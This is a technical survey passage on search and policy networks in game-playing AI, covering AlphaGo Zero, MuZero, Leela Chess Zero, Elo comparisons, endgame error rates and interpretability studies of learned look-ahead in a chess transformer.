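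Neither remedy helps if the values are wrong. Suppose the value network has the sign of B's value wrong, and B is really worth −0.4. Learning the search's target would then lower the policy's true average value from −0.14 to −0.35, and more simulations would lower it further unless they uncovered the mistake deeper in the tree. In self-play, the program keeps playing B and losing, and the results of those games eventually correct the error.

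Rajamäe (2026), in *Sample Efficient Game Strategy Through Active Demonstrations*, found signs of this problem in chess. He trained a Gumbel AlphaZero program on about 20 million self-play positions and used Stockfish to measure how many centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) each move lost against the best one. He also recorded how widely the evaluations in the tree below the chosen move varied during the search. In the half of positions where they varied least, the search's move lost 68 centipawns on average and the network's favourite move lost 78. In the 5 per cent where they varied most, the search's move lost 202 and the network's lost 195. Over all positions, the search's move lost slightly more, 126 centipawns against 121. These were weak players, rated around 1,200 among the bots on the chess site Lichess, and Rajamäe trained each version only once. Some of the search's extra losses may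 also come from the random numbers that Gumbel AlphaZero adds at the root. Even so, if poor values mislead the search, we would expect it to choose better moves than the network where evaluations vary little and worse ones where they vary most, as it did here.

A long search can also fail to correct a move's prior if the prior is so small that the search never tries the move. If an untried move starts with a value of 0 and c is 1, its score is P·√N, where P is its prior and N is the number of simulations so far. When another move is worth 0.4, the untried move needs a score above 0.4, at minimum, to get a visit. After 1,600 simulations, the number used in AlphaGo Zero, that requires a prior above 1 per cent. A move with a prior of 0.1 per cent would need more than 160,000 simulations.

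AlphaGo Zero mixes noise into the priors at the root, which helps the search try unlikely moves sooner. A noise draw of 0.1 would raise a move's prior from 0.1 per cent to about 2.6 per cent, enough for a visit after some 240 simulations. But the noise affects only the first move of each line. If the opponent's best reply has a very low prior, the search may still miss it and overrate the move that allows it.

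### Positions that the expert never reaches

A perfect set of targets can still produce a weak player if it covers the wrong positions. Suppose a network copies an expert with an error rate of 1 per cent on the expert's own positions, and after its first error never returns to such positions. In a task of 100 steps, it will spend 37 of them off course on average. If it had learned to recover at once, it would spend about one step off course. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (Saha, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives such compounding errors as one reason robots that only copy demonstrations do badly at long tasks.

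Dataset aggregation (DAgger), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, trains the learner on states it reaches itself. The learner acts, the expert supplies the action the expert would have taken in each state, and the learner trains again on all the examples collected so far. The expert must be able to answer in any state on request, which is tiring for a person but easy for a search program. Both the Atari training by Guo and colleagues and the expert iteration work on Hex follow this pattern.

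AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, takes its training positions from games in which the search chooses the moves. This suits a program that will always use the search, but it trains the network less on the positions that its own mistakes would lead to.

### Search for the targets or search for the moves

A program can use search to compute training targets, choose moves in training games, and choose moves after training. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separated these uses in MuZero on eight tasks, including Ms. Pacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9 × 9 Go and three simulated control problems. The table gives median scores across the tasks, on a scale where 0 per cent is the score of an untrained network and 100 per cent is that of full MuZero, which also searches after training.

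| Source of the targets | Source of the moves in training | Source of the moves after training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of look-ahead | Network | Network | 46.7% |
| Full search | Network | Network | 68.5% |
| One step of look-ahead | Search | Network | 66.7% |
| Full search | Search | Search (full MuZero) | 100% |

Better targets and better training games each close about 40 per cent of the gap to full MuZero, and the two effects are too similar to rank. Better training games help because a stronger player reaches states that a weak one never sees, and the network learns from those states even when its targets come from a single step of look-ahead. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that planning helps mostly during training, in these two ways, rather than when the finished program acts.

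Deep search was often unnecessary. Looking two steps ahead did surprisingly well even in Go, and shallow trees with simple random continuations matched more elaborate searches except on the hardest reasoning tasks. The full MuZero agent in these experiments won 72 per cent of its Go games against a program of strong amateur level, so the result may not extend to professional strength on a full-sized board. Planning alone did not produce strong performance in unfamiliar situations, though with a good model it could make up for small changes.

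Tree search may not be needed for Atari. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) matched MuZero's Atari score while acting directly from its policy network, with no deep search. It updates the policy by regularised optimisation and learns a model alongside. This fits the result of Grill and colleagues. If a search approximately maximises value minus a penalty for moving away from the prior policy, a program with good enough value estimates can solve that problem without building a tree.

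### Packing shelves and unloading trucks

A robot can put down a box in infinitely many places, so no search can try every action. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues) gives a general method for evaluating and improving a policy using small samples of actions. Two robotics studies from 2026 show how much the results depend on the policy that proposes those samples.

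Saha and colleagues trained a robot policy to pack shelves and stack objects. The policy first learned by copying demonstrations of the robot moving a single object. MCTS in a physics simulator then combined such moves into long plans, adding candidate actions at a state only as it visited that state more often. The researchers trained the policy on every feasible action the search had tried, and trained a value network to predict which actions led to success. After training, the robot acted without search.

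Over the rounds of training, the policy's success rate when acting alone rose from 13.3 to 46.7 per cent on shelf-packing problems that it had not trained on. Success reached 80.0 per cent when the value network ranked the policy's proposals. The value network therefore held much of the information gained from search about the consequences of actions, such as which placements leave room for later objects. A version that drew 16 candidate actions at the first visit and never added more had no successes. The tests used only 15 layouts. On a real robot, the system packed the shelf in two of three trials, while the original policy failed in all three. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that if the initial policy rarely proposes feasible actions, the search may find no long plans to learn from.

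Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, used a simpler expert to unload boxes from a simulated truck. It draws 100 actions from the policy, simulates the start of each and carries out the one with the best outcome. This expert is no better than the policy if all 100 actions are alike. Training on ordinary demonstration data tends to cause this, because the data contains only one action per situation. In one test position, ten samples from such a policy all aimed for the same grasp. The researchers therefore recorded ten demonstrated actions per situation to train a second policy, whose ten samples covered three of the four possible grasps.

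Both policies then went through expert iteration. The policy with varied proposals improved in success rate and speed, while the other also succeeded more often but barely got faster. In later rounds, the varied policy's success rate fell slightly. Chew Chia and colleagues attribute this to imperfect copying between rounds and falling diversity, so the policy may have kept a smaller share of the expert's lead, and the lead itself may have shrunk. They measured every round with the search switched on, so their results don't show how much the network improved without it.

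## How much of the search's strength ends up in the network?

Switching the search off after training shows how well the network plays alone. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind did this with the larger AlphaGo Zero network, which they had trained for 40 days. In their tournament between Go programs, the network reached 3,055 Elo when it always played its most probable move and 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move.

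It is tempting to divide these numbers and say that the network kept 59 per cent of the strength, but only the gap of 2,130 points means anything. A player rated D points below an opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

per game, which here is about one win in 211,000 games.

Nobody played that many games, so the figure depends on the programs rated in between, which were AlphaGo Fan (3,144), AlphaGo Lee (3,739) and AlphaGo Master (4,858). Adding up the steps assumes that A's results against B and B's results against C predict A's results against C. Even the single step from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master implies that AlphaGo Lee would win only about one game in 630. We can safely conclude only that the network alone would practically never beat the full program.

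The network was still a strong player without search. Its rating implies that it would win about 37 per cent of its games against AlphaGo Fan, which used search and had beaten the European champion in 2015.

A longer search widens the gap without any change in the network, so the gap doesn't measure how well the network copied its expert. The training targets came from searches of 1,600 simulations, and five seconds is enough time for several times as many. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a chess program is rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move. The increase from 10,000 to 100,000 simulations added 137 points, which widened the gap from 1,456 points to 1,593.

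### Copying Stockfish

A better test of copying compares a network with the fixed expert that produced its training data. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, did this with Stockfish 16. They had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in the positions from 10 million Lichess games. This gave 15.3 billion evaluations, which would take a single processor about 24 years.

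The researchers then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict these evaluations. They converted each Stockfish evaluation to a winning chance between 0 and 100 per cent, and the network predicted which of 128 equal intervals it fell into. The largest network had 270 million parameters and 16 layers. To choose a move, it evaluated every legal move separately and played the best, which takes about 30 forward passes in an average position.

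In a tournament between programs, the largest network reached 2,299 Elo and Stockfish, with the same 50 milliseconds per legal move, reached 2,711. With a gap of 412 points, the network should score about 8.5 per cent against Stockfish, its expert. The network also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, each of which requires a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so memorization can't explain this result. Stockfish solved 99.8 per cent, so the network failed about 23 times as often.

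Larger networks did better, but the gains shrank. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling the size from there added 40. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether even larger networks would close the gap.

Part of the gap comes from the targets. Every forced mate counted as a 100 per cent chance of winning, so training did not favour a mate in three over a mate in five. The network also carried no plan from one move to the next, so it could switch between winning plans until it lost the win. To prevent this, the researchers used Stockfish to pick from the network's five best moves whenever the network and Stockfish both gave all five a winning chance above 99 per cent. The published ratings therefore include a little search in positions that were already won.

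The same tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. The table compares networks with searches. Ratings from different tournaments use different scales, so only the gaps within each tournament can be compared, and only roughly.

| Network | Alone | Search | With search | Gap | Network's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5 seconds | 5,185 | 2,130 | 1 in 211,000 |
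| Self-play program of 2026 (chess) | 1,658 | 100,000 simulations | 3,251 | 1,593 | 1 in 9,600 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 400 simulations | 2,470 | 693 | 1.8% |
| Leela T82 (chess) | 2,292 | 400 simulations | 2,858 | 566 | 3.7% |
| Ruoss and colleagues (chess) | 2,299 | Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2,711 | 412 | 8.5% |

### The strongest networks without search

The strongest chess networks now come from the Leela project. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 191 million parameters to predict the visit counts from Leela's self-play games, in which the search ran 600 simulations per move. With one forward pass per move, the transformer plays at 2,374 ± 37 Elo, compared with 2,299 on the same scale for the network of Ruoss and colleagues, and uses about one fifty-sixth as much computation per move.

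The network can also play by its value output, evaluating the position after each legal move and choosing the move that leaves the opponent worst off. This raises its rating to 2,466 ± 36. The method is a search one move deep, although the literature usually counts it as play without search.

Much depends on the network's design. An older Leela network of about the same size, built from convolutional layers like AlphaZero's, reached only 2,096 when playing by its policy. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that each square in a convolutional network gathers information from adjacent squares, layer by layer, so the network struggles with pieces that act on each other from far away. A transformer can connect any two squares in one layer. The two networks also had different training data, so design may not explain the whole difference. But Monroe and colleagues found that their transformers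 became equally strong whether the training games came from searches with convolutional networks or with transformers. They concluded that an expert's playing strength matters far more than the type of network inside it.

Recent gains have been small. Two years earlier, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reported 2,347 for a somewhat larger network playing by its policy, a figure within the margin of error of the new result.

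Like AlphaGo Zero, Leela trains on positions from games played with search, which may not suit a network that plays without it. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) therefore trained the Leela network further on games it played against itself without search. After 2,000 training steps, the best version had gained about 17 Elo points and scored 52 per cent in 1,000 games against the original. The researchers warn that even this gain may be too high, since they picked the best of many variants. So the network had little left to gain this way, at least from such a short training run.

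A version trained only on puzzles solved 96.8 per cent of a large puzzle set, compared with 93.9 per cent for the original, but was 258 points weaker in games. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor guide to how much of a search's overall strength a network has kept.

### Why one network has several ratings

Ruoss and colleagues describe their network as playing at grandmaster level because it reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess. Its rating against bots there was only 2,299. They suggest three reasons for the gap: people resign lost positions, while bots play on and give the network a chance to spoil its win; bots punish tactical mistakes more severely; and the two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale.

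The network's rating against people also depends on the time control. In blitz, a person has a few minutes for the whole game. With an hour or two, the person would play better and the network would play the same, so its rating would probably fall. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" because, they note, nobody has tested these networks in slow games. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a Leela network won all five games against one human player rated above 2,100. This is weak evidence that the network plays at grandmaster level, because a player only 200 points stronger than the opponent would win five in a row about a quarter of the time.

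A network's measured strength also depends on whether it plays its most probable move or picks a move at random according to its probabilities. In one endgame that Miłosz and colleagues show, only one move gives checkmate, and the network assigns it 68.7 per cent. The network always plays that move if it chooses the most probable one, but misses it almost one time in three if it picks at random. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports tournaments using each method, with a Leela network's rating fixed at 2,292 as the reference. Its opponents' ratings averaged 1,043 when they played their most probable moves and 749 when they picked at random.

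Even the benefit of search depends on the opponents. Adding 400 simulations to Leela's policy raised its rating by 566 points in the tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, but by 396 against bots on Lichess. Ratings of the same network also differ between papers. Ruoss and colleagues list AlphaZero's policy network at 1,777 in their final table, while Monroe and Chalmers list it at 1,620, a figure they took from the same project. A difference of 50 points between two papers is therefore weak evidence about which network is better.

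### Endgames with known answers

Where perfect play is known, errors are easier to interpret than ratings. Computer-generated tables give the result of every legal move in chess positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used these tables to check Leela's moves in endgames with three and four pieces. They tested the positions in which a wrong move could change the result, and counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

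They compared a network from early in training with one from late in the same run. Added up over six kinds of four-piece endgame, with 20.6 million positions in all, the error rates were as follows:

| | Network alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early network | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Late network | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

The late network made 47,581 mistakes alone and 714 with search, a reduction of more than 98 per cent. In three-piece endgames, it made five alone and none with search.

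On the table's other diagonal, the late network without search made fewer than a third as many mistakes as the early network with search. It was better in every kind of endgame except queen against rook, where it made 4,011 mistakes to the early search's 3,750. So over the whole of training, a network can learn more than the early searches could find, even though search at the end of training is still much better than the network alone.

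Haque and colleagues sorted the mistakes in queen-against-rook endgames by the number of moves to the deciding mate. With search, Leela made mistakes only when the mate was far off. Without search, the late network also made mistakes when the mate was close, and did so most at distances that few positions have. They did not check whether those positions were also rare in training. If they were, the network's mistakes come from having too few examples, rather than from too little time, as with search.

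Search occasionally chose a worse move than the network alone. In one position, the network slightly preferred the only winning move but overrated the position after a drawing move. Because of this error, the search still chose the drawing move after 1,600 simulations and switched to the winning move only at about 2,700.

### Paying in training or in search

A program can reach a given playing strength with a well-trained network and a short search, or with a less well-trained network and a long search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off by training AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex on small boards. He kept the search at 64 positions per move during training, as *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) notes in its reanalysis of his data, and varied it afterwards. He found that training computation and search computation could substitute for each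 other according to a simple rule.

This surprised Jones at first, because it had seemed that improving play would take much less computation after training than during it. His explanation is that a search only has to improve the choice in one position, while training has to improve the network on every position that could come up.

Which is cheaper overall depends on how many moves the program will play. Suppose a network costs 1 unit of computation to train and needs a millionth of a unit of search per move to reach some strength. Suppose also that ten times the training would allow a tenth of the search (these are round numbers for illustration, not Jones's). The totals for M moves are

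1 + M/1,000,000 and 10 + M/10,000,000

They are equal at 10 million moves. Beyond that, the longer training pays for itself, as amortisation promises.

Jones cautions that the regularity may be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that later work on Connect Four and Pentago also found playing strength growing predictably with training computation, but this supports only the training half of the exchange. In chess, extra search does not always make up for a weaker network. The developers of the 2026 self-play program also trained a much smaller network to imitate the full one. With 100,000 simulations per move, the smaller network reached a rating of 2,873, about 240 points below the full network with 10,000.

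### A fixed number of layers

If the fixed number of layers limits chess networks, they should do worse on problems that take longer to work out. Miłosz and colleagues tested the original Leela network on forced mates of different lengths and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move the network chose preserved the forced mate.

| Mate in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

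Longer puzzles offer more chances to go wrong, and the first move itself is also harder to find when the mate is further away. A correct first move in a mate in five leaves a mate in four. If those remaining puzzles are about as hard as the average mate in four, the network finds the first move in roughly 58.0/77.2, or 75 per cent, of the mates in five.

The number of layers is not the only cause, since further training raised the score on mates in four to about 81 per cent with the same layers. On puzzles that the original network failed, the correct move was its second choice 71 per cent of the time. Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth of a small network while keeping the number of parameters constant. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5 per cent with 8 layers, 81.3 with 16 and 79.5 with 32. The deeper networks had to have narrower layers, so this shows only that depth beyond 16 layers wasn't worth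 the loss of width at that size.

The ladder is a standard example of a long calculation in Go. The attacker leaves a group of stones with only one adjacent empty point. The defender plays there, which gives the group two empty points, and the attacker fills one of them, so the group is again one move from capture. As this repeats, the stones form a staircase across the board. If the staircase reaches the edge, the attacker captures the group, but if it meets one of the defender's stones, the group usually escapes. Whether the first move is good therefore depends on a stone that may be on the other side of the board.

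A ladder can take about 60 moves to play out, according to xela in *How LZ reads out ladders*, a forum thread about the Go program Leela Zero. Each simulation adds only one position to the tree, so the search needs dozens of simulations along the same line to reach the end. An untrained network doesn't guide the search along that line, which may be why AlphaGo Zero learned ladders so late. KataGo, another Go program, avoided the problem by including information about ladders in its network's input, according to a passage from the KataGo paper quoted in the forum thread *A very simple game*.

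A network could judge a 60-move ladder with about 15 convolutional layers. Every four moves, two by each side, extend the ladder one point along the diagonal, so 60 moves cover about 15 points, and each layer can pass information from a point to its diagonal neighbour. The layers could therefore carry a signal along the ladder's path and register whether it meets a stone or the edge first. AlphaGo Zero's smaller network had 39 layers. This shortcut would work for a plain ladder, but it could fail if the defender's moves also threatened the attacker's stones along the way.

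*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) found that a very small part of Leela Zero, an open-source reproduction of AlphaGo Zero, is causally responsible for the network's judgement of ladders. This suggests that the network has a specialised routine for ladders rather than a general ability to play out long lines, though a small routine could still trace a ladder's path across the board point by point.

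Complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, provides a more general argument against replacing search with a network. A Go position on an n × n board might require a calculation in which each step depends on the result of the one before. If the number of steps grows with n and no shortcut exists, a network with a fixed number of layers must fail on some positions of this kind once the board is large enough. A search can run for as many steps as the position requires.

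The conclusion is about what happens as n grows, and doesn't establish the board size at which failures begin. A 19 × 19 board has a finite number of positions, so in principle a large enough network could store the right move for each. No real network could do this for about 10^172 arrangements of stones, but proving that a network of a particular size must fail on this board would require a bound for that size and that board. The argument also concerns the hardest positions, and a network could fail on those and still play well in nearly every game. But good play on an ordinary board doesn't show that the network has learned a method that would work on larger ones.

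## Does a chess network look ahead within a single pass?

A network's moves alone do not show whether it plans, so researchers can also examine the numbers inside the network while it computes a move, and change some of them to see what the move depends on. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, which chose each move in a single forward pass.

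### A knight sacrifice on g6

In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, Black's king is in the corner on h8, behind a pawn on h7. White gives check by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the h-pawn, which opens the column in front of the king. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. A human player would justify the knight's move by the mate that follows. They wanted to know whether the network also represents the rook's move when it chooses the knight's.

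Leela's network is a transformer that keeps a separate list of 768 numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Fifteen layers update these lists in sequence. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which carry information between squares. For every pair of squares, each head computes a weight that sets how much information passes from one to the other. The network then scores a move using only the activations on the square where the piece starts and the square where it lands. Information stored on the landing square of a later move can therefore normally affect the score only if some layer first carries it to one of those two squares.

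To apply activation patching to this puzzle, the researchers first made a small change to the board. They put an obstacle on h6, between the rook's landing square and the king, which spoils the mate. They ran the network on both boards. Then they ran it on the original board again, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the changed board, and ran the remaining layers as usual. If the probability of the knight's move drops sharply, the network's choice of that move depended on the replaced activations. In early layers, patching h6, where the two boards differ, caused the biggest drop. In middle layers the biggest drop came from patching h4, where the rook will land, and in late layers from patching g6.

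Attention ablation sets an attention weight to zero, which cuts the link between two squares in one head. The relevant link here runs from h4 to g6, because the network would need a link like it for the rook's move to influence the knight's.

Probing trains a small separate model to read information from the activations. The probe for this puzzle would give every square y the score

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_g6)

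where h_y stands for the activations on square y, and the researchers fit the matrices U and V to other puzzles. If h4 gets the highest score, the activations contain the landing square of the third move. The network might still make no use of that information, which is why the other two methods are needed as well.

### The average over 22,500 puzzles

The researchers measured effects in log odds, which are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a move with probability p. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than that square, the first move's landing square and the changed square. This largest effect averaged 0.55, enough to take a move from 50 per cent to 37 per cent. Comparing one square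 with the strongest of 61 probably understates how unusual the third move's square is.

Of the attention heads patched one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest effect. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, the highest of its 4,096 attention weights is the one from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this one weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

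Jenner and colleagues found other heads that connect squares a piece could move between, 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They then took puzzles that continue beyond the third move, and stopped the heads for the piece that makes the third move from carrying information out of the square it lands on. In the knight puzzle, this would block the link from h4 to the king. The log odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, made little difference.

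After layer 12, the probe picked the third move's landing square correctly in 92 per cent of the held-out puzzles. The same kind of probe was right in only 15 per cent when applied to a network with random weights, so most of the information must come from what Leela's network had learned.

### Which puzzles they chose

Jenner and colleagues started with about 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line at least three moves long, and used a tiny Leela network with 390,000 parameters to filter out the easy ones. They kept a puzzle only if the tiny network gave each of the player's moves in that line a probability of at most 10 per cent and the full network gave each at least 50 per cent. The tiny network also had to give the opponent's first reply at least 50 per cent, because the third move can't be predicted if the second is uncertain. About 2.5 per cent of the puzzles passed.

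They chose the changed boards in a similar way. From a few hundred small changes per position, they kept those that cut the full network's probability for the right move to below 10 per cent but hardly affected the tiny network. Changes that strongly affected both networks would have pointed to simpler mechanisms, such as checking whether a pawn attacks the landing square.

These filters depend only on the two networks' outputs, and the researchers did not tune them to the results, so the selection probably did not produce the gap between 1.88 and 0.55. But it does limit what the gap tells us about chess in general. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent takes a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles. Where the two squares differed, the effects were generally much weaker,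 and cutting the one special link in L12H12 had less effect than cutting all its other links.

Jenner (2024), in a LessWrong post of the same title, adds that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, though this is an informal impression. He also notes that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in ordinary positions, which add up over a game. The experiments therefore show that the network uses information about future moves in some sharp tactical positions, but they provide little evidence about how it plays the rest of the game.

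### Longer lines and rival moves

Jenner distinguishes look-ahead from search. The 2024 experiments followed one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines. A network could in principle examine only one promising line and fall back on a safe move if that line fails.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines both how long the lines are that a network considers and how many it considers. Cruz grouped puzzles by where the moves land, with one digit per move and the same digit for moves to the same square. The knight sacrifice belongs to group 112, because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. In group 11223, the player sacrifices a piece, sacrifices a second one elsewhere, and makes the fifth move on a new square. Patching the square of the fifth move had a strong effect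 in this group, but almost none in group 11233, where the fifth move captures the piece that the opponent has just moved.

L12H12 shows the same pattern. It links the squares when the player moves to a square, the opponent captures there and the player then moves elsewhere. It does this whether the sequence spans moves one to three or three to five. The head matters most when the line ends in checkmate. Another head, L12H17, is more active in longer lines without a mate. So the network appears to reuse one mechanism at different distances, but the mechanism serves a particular kind of tactic. In groups 122 and 123, patching any single head had little effect.

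The network has less information about moves further ahead. In seven-move puzzles, a probe found the seventh move's landing square more often than a probe on a random network did, but its accuracy was low. Cruz takes seven moves to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Probes found some information about the opponent's moves, but patching never showed a direct role for them when they landed on squares that no other move used.

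To test whether the network considers rival lines, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, between which the network was about evenly split. Patching the landing square of B's third move often made the network more likely to play A, and patching that of A's third move often made it more likely to play B. This suggests that the network had processed both lines. However, the probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so anything that weakens B automatically makes A more likely. The result therefore shows that the network uses each continuation to support its own first move, but not that it weighs the two continuations against each other before computing the final probabilities.

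*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports similar evidence from BT4, a newer Leela network. Lin and colleagues split the network's computation into many small features, such as "an enemy rook defends this square along its row". For each of the network's two most probable moves, they found the 100 features that most affected its probability. On average, the two moves shared only about 13 of these features, and about 3 when one move was clearly more probable. Removing a feature mostly changed later features for the same move. The network thus seems to process candidate moves in parallel, with little interaction until the end. If this is search, it covers a few parallel lines, without the branching and backing up of results that MCTS performs.

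### A plan or a pattern?

The LessWrong commenter p.b. objected, in a comment on Jenner's post, that a network could produce all this evidence without looking ahead. Suppose it learns that a knight's move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it learns when the sacrifice fails, for example when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4. Such a network has learned a pattern that spans several moves. The pattern depends on what is happening on h4, so patching h4 would hurt the network's performance just as much as if it looked ahead.

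According to p.b., a network that looks ahead differs from one that relies on patterns in how it handles combinations it has never seen. If no training position contained a bishop that could block this mate, the network that relies on patterns would play the sacrifice and miss the block, even if it had a sound mechanism for working out where bishops can move. The network that looks ahead would follow the moves, find the block and reject the sacrifice. Patching and probing cannot distinguish the two networks on positions where both succeed.

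Jenner replied that he sees no sharp line between the two. A network might learn the rule about g6 only for these squares. It might also apply the rule to a mirror image of the position, or learn more generally that the h-pawn cannot safely capture because it shields the king, which would cover captures on g6 by any piece. If it keeps generalising, it ends up with something that deserves to be called an algorithm. He guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, and cited its attention heads, which do the same job in a wide range of positions.

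According to p.b., recognising even a broad pattern is still pattern recognition, not lookahead. To test for lookahead, p.b. proposed a thought experiment in which a network learns both to choose moves and to predict forced mates, but its mate-prediction data leaves out one type of combination. The network would still know the right moves. If it looked ahead, it could follow them to the end and recognise the mate, whereas a network that relied on patterns could not. Jenner expected the network to predict the omitted mates if the type was narrow, but was less sure about a broad type such as all back-rank mates. He also thought the result would depend on how much computation the two tasks share, so even this experiment might not settle their disagreement. Cruz likewise says that his results cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

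The features that Lin and colleagues found in BT4 also leave open whether the network looks ahead. In one position, White's queen can give mate on h7 because the bishop on d3 supports it and Black's rook does not defend the square. When the researchers made the network treat h7 as defended by the rook, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8 to 9.3 per cent. The network evidently chooses the move for the right reasons, but those reasons are facts about the current board. It would need them whether it calculated the mate or recognised a well-learned pattern.

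### Composed problems

Later in 2024, p.b. tried to distinguish between the two explanations using chess problems composed for difficulty and beauty. These rarely resemble positions from games, so stored patterns should help less. Out of 193,704 problems from a German chess problem society, 1,895 had normal rules, a solution that Stockfish confirmed, and exactly one winning move. Of these, 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten moves.

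Leela's network found the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. It solved longer mates somewhat more often than shorter ones, though p.b. argued that longer mates should be harder if the network was following the line to the mate. Its value output should also have been high if it had found a forced win, but it gave White a winning chance of around 40 per cent in the mates it solved, whatever their length, and around 30 per cent in those it failed. When White was far behind in material, the predicted chance dropped to almost nothing even if the first move was correct.

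The result about length is hard to interpret. As p.b. notes, composers of short problems tend to put the surprise in the first move because there are few later moves. Short problems may therefore have harder first moves for reasons unrelated to calculation. On the forced mates that Miłosz and colleagues used, Leela's success did fall with length, even after adjusting for the larger number of moves it had to get right.

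The network's low winning chances are better evidence, because a player who had found a forced mate would not rate a win as unlikely. Jenner answered that these problems are often too hard for the network, which gets many first moves right because they look natural, without calculating why they win. He excluded such cases from his own puzzles by dropping any in which a much weaker network found the move. His answer is a fair explanation of the low winning chances, but it also means that a correct first move in a hard problem is often not evidence of look-ahead.

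Jenner and p.b. have broadly similar views of how Leela plays. Jenner finds it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expects the network to use most of its parameters for knowledge and patterns. According to p.b., the results are also compatible with a network that mostly recognises patterns and occasionally looks ahead. But Jenner does not share p.b.'s view that the test rules out a substantial role for calculation.

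### Right answers that the last layer removes

Both judged the network mainly by its final output. In the November 2026 version of *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined what the network studied by Jenner and colleagues would play if it stopped early. They switched off the contributions of all layers after a chosen point and computed move probabilities from what remained. A tournament between these shortened networks gave the following ratings, with layers numbered from 0 to 14.

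| Last active layer | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1,082 |
| 11 | 1,117 |
| 12 | 1,356 |
| 13 | 1,670 |
| 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

The steep rise in ratings starts at layer 12, where head L12H12 links the third move to the first. We would expect this if look-ahead contributed to playing strength, but the many other heads in that layer could also explain the rise. The ratings for earlier layers may be too low because the network's final step normally receives activations from layer 14.

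One of their examples closely resembles the knight sacrifice above, with a check on g3 and mate on h6. As more layers are kept, the shortened networks favor queen moves, then captures, then checks, and at layer 12 a quiet rook move. Only the full network plays the sacrifice. But in many other puzzles, a shortened network chooses the right move and the full network chooses a different one.

Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 such puzzles with almost the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, except that the full network had to get the first move wrong after an earlier layer had got it right. The network also had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the first had been played. With 15 layers to read from, some of these early successes could be due to chance. But in 63.4 per cent of the puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last layer's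 attention heads, so only the network's final processing step displaced it.

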